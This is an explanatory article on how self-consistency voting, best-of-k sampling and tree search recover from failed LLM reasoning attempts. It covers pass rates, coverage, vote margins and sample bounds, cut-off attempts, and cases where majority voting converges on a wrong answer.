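# Self-consistency, best-of-k sampling and tree search in LLM reasoning: how they recover from a failed attempt and what they cost

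## Why a single attempt fails and what the three remedies do

Self-consistency, best-of-k sampling and tree search help a large language model get more correct answers on problems that take several steps of reasoning, such as mathematics or programming. They leave the model unchanged and use extra computation while it answers. Self-consistency and best-of-k have the model solve the same problem many times, while tree search has it try several continuations of a partial solution. Researchers call this test-time compute or inference-time scaling, where "inference" means running a model after training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives longer chains of reasoning and multiple responses as examples. Extra attempts help because a model that fails a problem once will often solve it on another try.

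### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it picks a special end-of-response token or the output reaches a length limit.

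The program can pick the next token by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the example from Jurafsky and Martin, "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. The program divides the network's raw scores by a temperature setting before converting them to probabilities. Temperatures below 1 favour the leading token more strongly, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 leaves all four words between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

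Greedy decoding is a poor basis for retrying a failed maths problem, because a second run should repeat the first, mistake included. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines points out that commercial model services give varying outputs even at temperature 0, but this variation is an uncontrolled accident of how the services run. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that models that write long reasoning also often get stuck repeating the same text at low temperatures, especially under greedy decoding.

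In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This began as a prompting technique in which the user put worked examples into the prompt and the model imitated their form. Developers now train models to write such steps by default. The resulting reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning, often with checks and changes of course, before giving a short answer. An attempt, also called a "trajectory", "chain" or "rollout", is one complete sampled solution, from the prompt to the final answer.

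### How one token changes the outcome

Each token a language model picks becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so an early choice can settle the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. A model asked to name the current British head of state may start by writing that the year is 2021, which leads to Queen Elizabeth, or 2024, which leads to King Charles. To find such points, they went through finished responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 token by token, swapped in other tokens the model had rated probable there, and had it complete the text many times from each. On one trivia question, the correct name, Robin Tunney, stayed the leading answer until the 34th token, when the answers converged on a wrong name.

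In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 100 incorrect solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and restarted generation 64 times from every token. In each solution they found a token after which none of the 64 continuations reached the right answer. In their worked example the token is "owed", where "paid" would have led toward the right answer. When they barred the model from using that token and had it pick another, about 30% of single continuations were correct. In 87 of the 100 solutions, the token was not the one that human annotators had marked as the error, and it usually came earlier. So a visible mistake, such as a wrong sum, can result from earlier wording that looked harmless.

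These forks tend to occur where the model spreads probability over several tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses the term "forking tokens" for roughly the fifth of tokens with the highest uncertainty. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), 83% of the branching points in solutions to a 2024 US mathematics contest fall inside or right after a key reasoning step, for instance in the middle of an equation. A model that is able to solve a problem can therefore still fail because it sampled the wrong token at one of these points.

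### Slips, systematic errors and cut-off attempts

A single attempt can fail in three ways. A slip is an error that another attempt would probably avoid. A systematic error recurs in every attempt because it comes from the model rather than from random sampling. For example, the model may misread the question the same way each time or lack a fact that the solution needs. A cut-off attempt stops before it reaches an answer.

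For slips and systematic errors, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, borrow a decomposition from statistics. With $\hat{y}$ for the answer that comes out and $y^*$ for the correct one,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{y}-y^*\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]-y^*\|^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

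Combining many samples reduces the variance but does not change the bias. The noise term is error that no solver could remove, such as error from an ambiguous question. The equation is exact only for squared error on numerical answers, and Cai and colleagues use it only to make a qualitative point. They suggest drawing more samples when the answers vary but the correct one recurs. If every attempt sets up the same wrong equation, they suggest reformulating the problem, because more samples would use more compute without correcting the error. They offer this as a hypothesis for diagnosing failures and have not tested it in a controlled comparison.

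Some failures recur across repeated runs far more often than others. *CausalDS* (2026) reports three runs per data-science task by agents, which are models that write and execute code. When a failure in the data-science work itself occurred, it appeared in all three runs 51.9% of the time. The figure was 35.6% for reasoning failures and only 8.3% for tool and runtime failures such as crashes, which are therefore mostly chance errors.

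An attempt can also be cut off before it gives an answer. Reasoning counts towards the output limit, so a long chain can use up the limit before the answer begins. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) counts a run as an overflow when it reaches 32,000 tokens without the marker that closes the reasoning, and does not try to extract an answer from the unfinished text. Such an attempt scores zero, although *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that the zero reflects the token budget and not the model's ability. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) records another cause in models after further training, where the model generates its end-of-response token before it has closed its reasoning. How often attempts reach the limit depends heavily on the model. In *GVS5H* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra never reached a limit of 128,000 tokens in 500 single calls on coding tasks, whereas the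 open-weight Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 150 of 500. Many of those 150 had already written a complete solution earlier in the text.

Resampling can repair slips but not systematic errors, whatever the number of attempts, and it repairs cut-off attempts only some of the time. If the model merely wandered or fell into a loop, a fresh attempt may finish. If the problem needs more tokens than the limit allows, every attempt will be cut off and the remedy is a higher limit. These two cases are hard to tell apart. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reran selected runs with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and 341 of the 408 reruns ended in a valid answer. But a rerun is also a new draw, so the count doesn't separate the effect of the higher limit from that of trying again.

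### The pass rate

The pass rate, p, is the probability that one attempt by a given model on a given problem is correct. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives the usual estimate, which is the share of several attempts that succeed. The pass rate also depends on the settings, since the temperature affects which forks an attempt takes and the token limit affects how many attempts finish.

If attempts are independent draws, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. Three made-up problems show how differently that works out, here with k = 8:

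| Sample problem | p | Correct attempts expected in 8 | Chance of at least one correct in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 7.84 | over 99.99% |
| Middling | 0.4 | 3.2 | 98.3% |
| Hopeless | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Failures on the easy problem are rare slips. Attempts at the hopeless problem fail because of a systematic error or a token limit that no attempt can meet. A single attempt at the middling problem fails more often than not, but eight attempts almost always include a correct one.

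Real benchmarks contain a mixture of all three. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports a trial in which a model made eight attempts at each of 93 hard problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. It solved 11 problems every time, solved 32 on some attempts, and failed every attempt at the other 50. But a task with p = 0.1 stays unsolved through eight runs 43% of the time, as *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) points out, so some of those 50 may be difficult rather than impossible for the model.

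An average score does not show this mixture. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote formal specifications for 581 programming problems in three separate runs and succeeded on 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6% of them. The scores were similar, but many of the solved problems differed between runs. The model solved 202 problems in all three runs and 439 in at least one.

### What each remedy does

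Self-consistency needs only the prompt and a temperature above zero. The model generates k complete attempts independently from the same prompt, and a program returns the most common final answer without checking whether it is correct. The method relies on correct attempts agreeing with one another more than wrong attempts do. It suits answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or the letters of a multiple-choice question.

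Best-of-k also starts with k complete attempts at one prompt, but it then judges them with a verifier or a reward model. A verifier, such as a test suite or proof checker, accepts or rejects an answer, while a reward model is trained to score a finished solution. The method returns an attempt that the verifier accepts, or the one with the highest score. The attempts need not agree, so the method can return a single correct one among many wrong ones.

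Tree search takes the prompt and a value model, which is anything that scores an unfinished solution by its chance of ending correctly. The language model generates several candidates for the next step, the value model scores them, and the search continues only from the promising ones. Many versions can also return to an earlier step when a line of reasoning fails. The answer comes from a completed path, normally the one with the highest score. If an attempt goes wrong halfway through, tree search can keep the good first half and retry from there, whereas self-consistency and best-of-k sampling start again from the prompt.

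### Coverage, selection and the fixed budget

Each of these methods has to produce a correct answer in at least one of its attempts and then return that answer. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* that repeated sampling gives more chances of finding the correct answer, and that on tasks that are hard to verify, its success depends on how one picks among the samples.

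Coverage, which many papers write as pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. (*Bank-World* (2026) contrasts this with pass^k, which counts success only when all k attempts succeed.) Coverage can be high even when single attempts nearly always fail. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small reasoning model adding three-digit numbers in base 7 was right on 8% of first attempts, but its coverage with 32 attempts was 98%. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model's coverage was zero.

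Average accuracy doesn't determine coverage, because p varies so much between problems. On the 93 operations-research problems, the model was right in 26.9% of single attempts. If every problem had p = 0.269, at least one of eight attempts would succeed on about 92% of them. The actual coverage was 46.2%, since most attempts were on problems that the model either always or never solved.

Selection means choosing one answer from the attempts. Suppose eight attempts at the middling problem give three correct answers and five wrong ones. If the wrong answers all differ, the correct answer is the most common and wins a vote. If the wrong answers all agree, a vote returns the wrong answer, but a sound test suite would still find a correct attempt. When a method returns one of its k attempts, its accuracy cannot exceed its coverage, and selection determines how close it comes.

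In the simplest arrangement, the user also sets a fixed budget, with the same k or tree size for every problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used a fixed budget of eight, with eight models each making eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems, for 74,944 attempts in all. With that budget, the three sample problems take 24 attempts. The first attempt at the easy problem already has a 98% chance of being right, and all eight attempts at the hopeless one fail, leaving no correct answer to select. The seven extra attempts help mainly on the middling problem, where they raise the chance of having at least one correct answer from 40% to 98%.

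## Self-consistency: sampling many solutions and voting

Self-consistency needs neither a checker nor further training, so it is the easiest of the three remedies to add to an existing model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a substitute for greedy decoding. They expected correct attempts to agree more often than wrong ones because several lines of reasoning usually lead to a hard problem's one correct answer.

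### The procedure

For each problem, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample k attempts from the same prompt at a temperature above zero, each independent of the others.
2. Extract the final answer from each attempt. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is".
3. Discard the reasoning.
4. Count how often each answer occurs and return the most common one.

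With $a_i$ for the answer from attempt i, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if attempt i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise.

In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled attempt subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Both count as votes for 25 because only the final answers are compared. An attempt with bad reasoning therefore also counts as a vote for the right answer if it happens to reach it. In a question about towns named Albany, one attempt reached the right answer using population figures that were slightly off.

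The steps don't specify what to do when two answers tie or when an attempt contains no readable answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves unreadable attempts out of the count and requires a tie rule and a fallback output, both fixed in advance. These details can matter more than the number of votes. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) recomputed votes among nine attempts from stored outputs. For a small maths model on 500 MATH problems, an extraction rule that accepted only the last boxed expression found no usable answer in 36.5% of outputs. Voting accuracy was 37.4% under that rule and 54.9% with a mathematical parser. In an older collection, 22.6% of outputs were invalid, and counting them all as the same answer changed accuracy by as much as 49 points because they formed a large block of identical wrong votes.

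### What voting gained in 2022 and what it gains now

Wang and colleagues tested four models without training any of them: Google's UL2, LaMDA and PaLM, and OpenAI's GPT-3. The prompt contained a few worked examples, eight of them for arithmetic. They sampled 40 attempts per problem, repeated the whole experiment ten times and averaged the results. The baseline was one greedy attempt with the same prompt. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, they found these accuracies:

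| Model | One greedy attempt | Vote over 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion, code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Gains on other tasks were often smaller. PaLM went from 79.0% to 80.7% on a set of commonsense questions.

Voting helped more when the attempts differed more. When Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding and varied the attempts only by shuffling the order of the worked examples 40 times, LaMDA scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for sampling. When they had the model write bare equations instead of sentences, voting raised its accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.5%. They attributed the small gain to the equations being short, which left fewer places for attempts to diverge.

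Those models are now obsolete, and voting adds less to current ones on benchmarks they nearly solve. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Althoubi found that eight votes added 1.1 points to reasoning models that started between 94.8% and 96.4%, and 3.5 points to other models, which started between 84.4% and 90.2%. The vote removed a quarter of the errors in both groups, so reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to begin with.

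Harder problems leave more room for improvement, but voting still fails on many that at least one attempt solves. Hariri and colleagues gave the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking 80 attempts at each of 120 competition problems. A single attempt was right 75.6% of the time and the vote over all 80 was right 78.3% of the time, although at least one attempt was right on 91.7% of the problems.

### The correct answer needs the most votes, not most of the votes

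Whether a vote succeeds depends on the pass rate p and on how the wrong solutions are split among different answers. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) combines both in the vote margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most common wrong one. The margin is positive exactly when the correct answer is the single most likely answer. This can happen at a pass rate of 0.4 or even 0.1, if each wrong answer is less likely than the correct one.

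The table covers k = 5 attempts at the middling problem from the first section, where p = 0.4. It lists how many of the five are correct and the result of the vote in two extreme cases, when all wrong attempts give the same answer and when they all give different answers. Ties go to a random pick among the leading answers.

| Correct attempts out of 5 | Probability | Wrong answers all the same | Wrong answers all different |
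|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 25.9% | wrong | five-way tie, right 1 time in 5 |
| 2 | 34.6% | wrong, 2 votes to 3 | right, 2 votes to 1 |
| 3 | 23.0% | right | right |
| 4 or 5 | 8.7% | right | right |
| Vote is right | | 31.7% | 71.5% |

When a single attempt is right 40% of the time, voting over five attempts improves accuracy if the wrong answers differ and reduces it if they agree. The most common outcome is two correct attempts, and that row accounts for most of the difference between the two cases. Two correct votes win if the three wrong attempts give different answers but lose if all three give the same one. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is 92.2% in both cases. The next section discusses errors that agree.

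When only one wrong answer is possible, as in a yes-or-no question, the correct answer needs a majority to win the vote. If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.6, a vote over five attempts is correct 68.3% of the time, a modest gain over 60% for five times the attempts.

Gui and colleagues proved that these two extremes are the best and worst possible cases for any given number of correct attempts. In their example, 8 of 20 stored attempts are correct, again 40%, and the vote uses nine of the 20, drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong attempts agree and 97.8% if they all differ. Knowing only which attempts were correct is therefore not enough to predict how well voting would do.

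Real problems fall between the extremes. For Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. The average ran from 0.19 on AIME, a US mathematics contest with whole-number answers, to 0.77 on multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers. Across 104 combinations of model and task, Gui and colleagues found that voting accuracy exceeded the share of problems with a strict majority of correct votes by a median of 5.8 points. The difference comes from problems where the correct answer won without a strict majority, as in the two-to-one case in the table.

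### How many attempts the vote needs

The share of attempts that give an answer estimates the model's probability of producing it. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected squared error of this share, as a measure of whether the answer is correct, into two parts. One part is $p(1-p)/k$ for an answer of probability p, and it shrinks as the number of attempts k grows. The other comes from the model's own probabilities and is the same at any k, much like the bias in the decomposition by Cai and colleagues. At p = 0.4, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points with 5 attempts and 8 points with 40, so five attempts can easily reverse the order of two answers whose probabilities differ by 0.1 or 0.2.

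A standard inequality turns this into a number of attempts. Suppose the correct answer leads every rival by a margin of at least D. Take one rival and score each attempt +1 if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives the rival's and 0 if it gives any other. The expected score per attempt is at least D. The rival draws level or overtakes only if the total over k attempts is zero or less, which means that the average score fell short of its expected value by D or more. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely the average of independent, bounded quantities is to stray that far. For scores between −1 and +1 it gives

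$$\Pr(\text{rival draws level or overtakes}) \le e^{-kD^2/2}$$

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the bound this way and then adds up the probabilities for all rivals. With m rivals, the vote fails with probability at most $m\,e^{-kD^2/2}$. To push this below a chosen failure rate δ, it is enough to take

$$k \ge \frac{2\ln(m/\delta)}{D^2}$$

If p = 0.6 and the only rival answer has probability 0.4, the margin is 0.2, and the formula gives 150 attempts for the vote to be right 95% of the time. Halving the margin quadruples the number of attempts, so a margin of 0.1 gives 600.

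The formula gives a number of attempts that is certainly sufficient, but fewer are usually enough. In the example with a margin of 0.2, an exact calculation shows that fewer than 70 will do. The required number does grow as $1/D^2$, however. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, proved that with $1/D^2$ attempts or fewer, the vote still fails on some problems with a probability that does not shrink as D does. The correct answer's expected lead grows as kD, while random variation in the lead grows only as $\sqrt{k}$, so the lead stands out from the variation once k exceeds roughly $1/D^2$. Huang and colleagues also show that best-of-k needs only on the order of $1/D$ attempts if its reward model scores the correct answer highest, since one correct attempt is then enough.

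The margin is not the whole story either. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) derives a sharper bound on the chance that an answer with probability q catches one with a higher probability p:

$$e^{-k(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2}$$

Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, so the margin is 0.3. Hoeffding's bound guarantees that the vote picks the correct answer with at least 95% probability after 107 attempts, while the sharper bound guarantees this after 48. The sharper bound is lower because unlikely wrong answers get few votes, so their counts vary less and are less likely to overcome a given margin by chance.

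Accuracy on a whole benchmark levels off much sooner than one would expect from these numbers. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with 5 or 10 attempts, which captured most of the gain in their tests. Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 to 17 votes added between 0.19 and 0.56 points on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Many problems have a wide enough margin that a few votes settle them, and extra votes make things worse on problems with a negative margin, so only problems with a small positive margin keep improving. This is why later methods stop sampling early when the first votes agree.

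### When answers do not match as strings

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. Numbers need some normalization, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as one answer. For code, a program can run every candidate on the same inputs and treat candidates with identical outputs as one answer. Essays, summaries and open-ended explanations have no such test, because two good ones almost never match word for word.

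Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, had the language model judge agreement among the responses. They put all k sampled responses into one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one, which became the output. In one example, the answer is a list of names and no two responses contain the same list. The model chose the response whose names appeared most often in the others, which exact matching could not have found.

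They used eight samples and tested both Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The table gives some of their results, all from PaLM 2-L except the BIRD-SQL row. BIRD-SQL tests writing database queries, and the ordinary vote there compared the results of running them. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the share of answers that a trained judge model rated truthful.

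| Task | One greedy attempt | One sample picked at random | Ordinary vote | Model judges agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| MATH | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| BIRD-SQL | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 62.1 | 62.9 | not possible | 67.7 |

Where both kinds of vote were possible, letting the model judge the answers scored within half a point of counting them. In the maths rows, a single sampled attempt also did worse than a greedy one, so voting has to make up that loss before it can improve on greedy decoding.

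The judge model counts votes imperfectly, however. With 16 responses instead of 8, its accuracy on GSM8K fell, and its choices matched the true vote less often. Chen and colleagues suspected that the longer prompt and the model's weak counting caused the drop. The order of the responses made little difference. The researchers also asked the model for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one, which raised word overlap with the reference summaries by 2.2 points on one summarization benchmark and 1.4 on the other. Selecting for detail is closer to best-of-k than to voting, because the model is grading quality.

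Using a model as the judge has other drawbacks. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) points out that the model has to read all k responses again in a new prompt, which takes time, and that it may be biased. In an example in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), the judge compared maths solutions step by step but went straight to a conclusion when the responses were programs. *PoTRE* (2026) counts exact string matches on two benchmarks with structured answers, but it still uses a model for free-form finance questions, having it read up to 16 candidates and state their consensus.

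A judge of this kind can merge different wordings of one answer, but some problems have several correct answers that differ in substance. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) shows how these answers split the vote. Suppose 60% of attempts are valid, divided evenly between two different answers, and the other 40% all give the same invalid answer. Each valid answer then has a probability of 0.3 and the invalid one 0.4, so sampling more attempts makes the invalid answer more likely to win. A verifier that recognizes any valid answer would succeed as soon as one attempt was valid.

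### Replacing attempts that ran out of tokens

Reasoning models often run out of tokens before reaching an answer, but the usual explanation of why voting helps assumes that every attempt produces one. When Hariri and colleagues ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, 16% of its attempts hit a cap of 81,920 tokens at high reasoning effort, and none did at low effort.

In *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a single attempt with a vote over five, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6-plus on five benchmarks. Voting scored higher in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark they tested, by 5.98 points on average. An empty attempt could win the vote only if all five were empty, and they argue that replacing empty attempts accounts for much of the gain.

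The gain from voting was larger where single attempts more often gave no answer, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 14 combinations. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used up its 16,000-token budget without giving an answer on 51.2% of problems. With five attempts, 32.2% of problems still had no answer, and accuracy rose from 13.3% to 19.9%. Qwen3.6-plus never ran out of tokens, and voting raised its accuracy by 2.5 points on average, compared with 7.4 for the other two models.

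Resampling does little for problems that need more than 16,000 tokens nearly every time, and the cut-offs must cluster on such problems. If every problem had the same 51.2% chance of a cut-off on each attempt, all five attempts would end without an answer on only 3.5% of problems. The actual figure is 32.2%, about nine times higher.

The evidence for this account rests on 14 data points without significance tests, and the comparison between models that do and do not run out depends on Qwen3.6-plus alone. As Zhang and colleagues describe their method, a sampled attempt that runs out gets a second call, which shows the model its unfinished reasoning and asks it to commit to an answer, but the single-attempt baseline gets no such call. Part of the gain may therefore come from this finishing pass and not from having five attempts. They suggest that a finishing pass on cut-off attempts might deliver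 much of the benefit with far less compute, but they did not test it separately.

A finishing pass is easy to build. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) appends a sentence in which the model announces that it has run out of thinking budget and will now answer. What the pass can recover follows from a formula in Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), *The Coupling Tax*:

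$$\text{accuracy} = F\,\alpha_c + (1-F)\,\alpha_t$$

Here F is the share of attempts that finish within the limit, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of those attempts, and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy of the ones that do not finish. With a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its attempts and got 99.0% of them right. A program that searched the unfinished attempts for a number got 31.8% of them right, for an overall accuracy of 56.9%. A finishing pass can raise only $\alpha_t$, so it can help most when many attempts hit the limit.

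Nie and colleagues measured this on MATH-500 by running the same two-stage pipeline with and without a separate answering call. At a limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens, which 91% of reasoning chains would have exceeded, the call added 12.2 points. At 4,096 tokens, which 55% would have exceeded, it added 2.2 points.

Models can often answer correctly from part of their reasoning. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models forced to answer after three quarters of their reasoning lost almost no accuracy, and after one quarter they still solved nearly half of the problems they had originally got right. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* covers seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Forcing an answer after 16,000 tokens gave an overall accuracy of 76.8%, against 76.9% with no limit, but most attempts had already finished by then. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, accuracy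 was 71.7%. The same models scored 53.4% with no reasoning, so some of the forced answers were right because multiple-choice questions are easy to guess. Answers to open-ended mathematics problems are much harder to guess.

None of these experiments compares a finishing pass with four extra attempts on the same problems, so the finishing pass, which uses less compute, is still only a plausible remedy. The two can also be combined, since a finishing pass lets a cut-off attempt contribute an answer to the vote. That answer may deserve less weight, though, because in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* the forced answers were right only 56% of the time on the questions where the 1,500-token cut took effect.

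## When the most common answer is wrong

With enough attempts, self-consistency nearly always returns the answer that the model gives most often. On some problems that answer is wrong, and sampling more attempts then makes the vote less likely to be right, even though the correct answer becomes more likely to appear among them.

### The modal ceiling

As k grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the vote settles on the most probable answer, the mode. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, with many attempts, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the mode is correct. They call this limit the modal ceiling. It depends only on the model's answer probabilities, so a larger k cannot raise it.

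When a problem's most common answer is wrong, voting accuracy falls towards zero as the number of attempts grows, while coverage rises towards one. The table shows this for the middling problem (p = 0.4) when every wrong attempt gives the same answer.

| Attempts | Vote is right | At least one attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 92.2% |
| 15 | 21.3% | 99.95% |
| 25 | 15.4% | over 99.99% |
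| 101 | about 2% | over 99.99% |

Bay and Yearick call the difference between coverage and voting accuracy the identifiability gap, because the model sometimes produces the correct answer but the vote does not identify it. They measured the gap in two published collections of attempts. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage and 87% voting accuracy. With 256 attempts per problem on MATH-500, the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 88% coverage, but its voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. More than half of its attempts were correct on only 20% of the problems, so most of that 45% came from problems where the correct answer won without a majority.

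Majority voting still misses some correct answers in newer models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models make 16 attempts at each of 150 problems from recent mathematics contests. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the attempts 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 attempts in 43% of cases (confidence interval 32% to 56%). Even a perfect selection method would therefore have corrected fewer than half of the wrong votes, because in the other cases the model had not produced the correct answer.

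Bay and Yearick recommend stopping after roughly as many attempts as the model has "effective answers", which they compute as one divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Two equally likely answers give a value of 2. In the MATH-500 collection, the median was about 13. This is a reasonable guide for a benchmark as a whole but a poor one for a single problem. If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.51 and a wrong one with probability 0.49, the recommendation is to stop after about two attempts. But the margin is only 0.02, so by the $1/D^2$ rule from the previous section it takes thousands of votes to tell which answer leads.

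### The correlation ceiling

Bay and Yearick also describe a correlation ceiling, which limits how precisely repeated attempts can measure a model's average accuracy. It has no bearing on which answer a vote returns. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model solves a certain kind of problem, and runs k attempts at each problem in a sample. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share that problem's difficulty. If r is the correlation between their outcomes, the k attempts are worth only

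$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent attempts, each at a different problem. Survey statisticians use the same formula for interviews within one household, since eight members of a family give less information about a city than eight strangers.

The formula follows from the variance of the number of correct attempts. If the average pass rate is s, each attempt contributes a variance of $s(1-s)$, and each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of attempts contributes a covariance of $r\,s(1-s)$. The total is $k\,s(1-s)\,[1+(k-1)r]$, so correlation inflates the variance by the factor in brackets. As k grows, $k_{\text{eff}}$ rises toward a limit of $1/r$.

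Bay and Yearick estimated r, the correlation between attempts at the same problem, at between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH. With r = 0.48, eight attempts at a problem give as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and ten thousand give as much as 2.1. If the benchmark stands in for a larger class of problems, a researcher with a limited budget should therefore make about two attempts per problem and spend the rest on more problems. If the aim is to measure the score on exactly these problems, more attempts keep improving the estimate.

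Nearly all of this r comes from some problems being harder than others, so it would be a mistake to use it in a calculation about voting. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions on the same MATH-500 problems and found a correlation within a problem of about 0.0007, which is practically zero. A hundred votes on one problem are therefore independent, and voting stalls only because all the votes come from a distribution whose most common answer is wrong.

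### How most problems can lose while the average gains

Average accuracy can hide how often voting hurts. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, made 64 attempts at each question, and Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single attempt with the expected accuracy of a vote over all 64.

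Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them before analysing the other 151. One prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions for both models. The held-out questions bore this out, with losses on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. The results for all 198 were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
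| Average accuracy, one attempt | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Both results can hold because a loss is usually smaller than a gain. When the mode is wrong, voting can lose at most the model's original pass rate, which is below 50% because some wrong answer is more common. When the mode is right, accuracy climbs towards 100% with more votes. With four options, the correct answer can be the mode with a probability just above 25%, so the gain can approach 75 points. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them its pass rate is 10% and the mode is wrong, so with enough votes each loses 10 points. On one the pass rate is 30% and the mode is right, so it gains 70 points. The model always solves the other three. Voting hurts six questions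 and helps one, but average accuracy rises from 39% to 40%.

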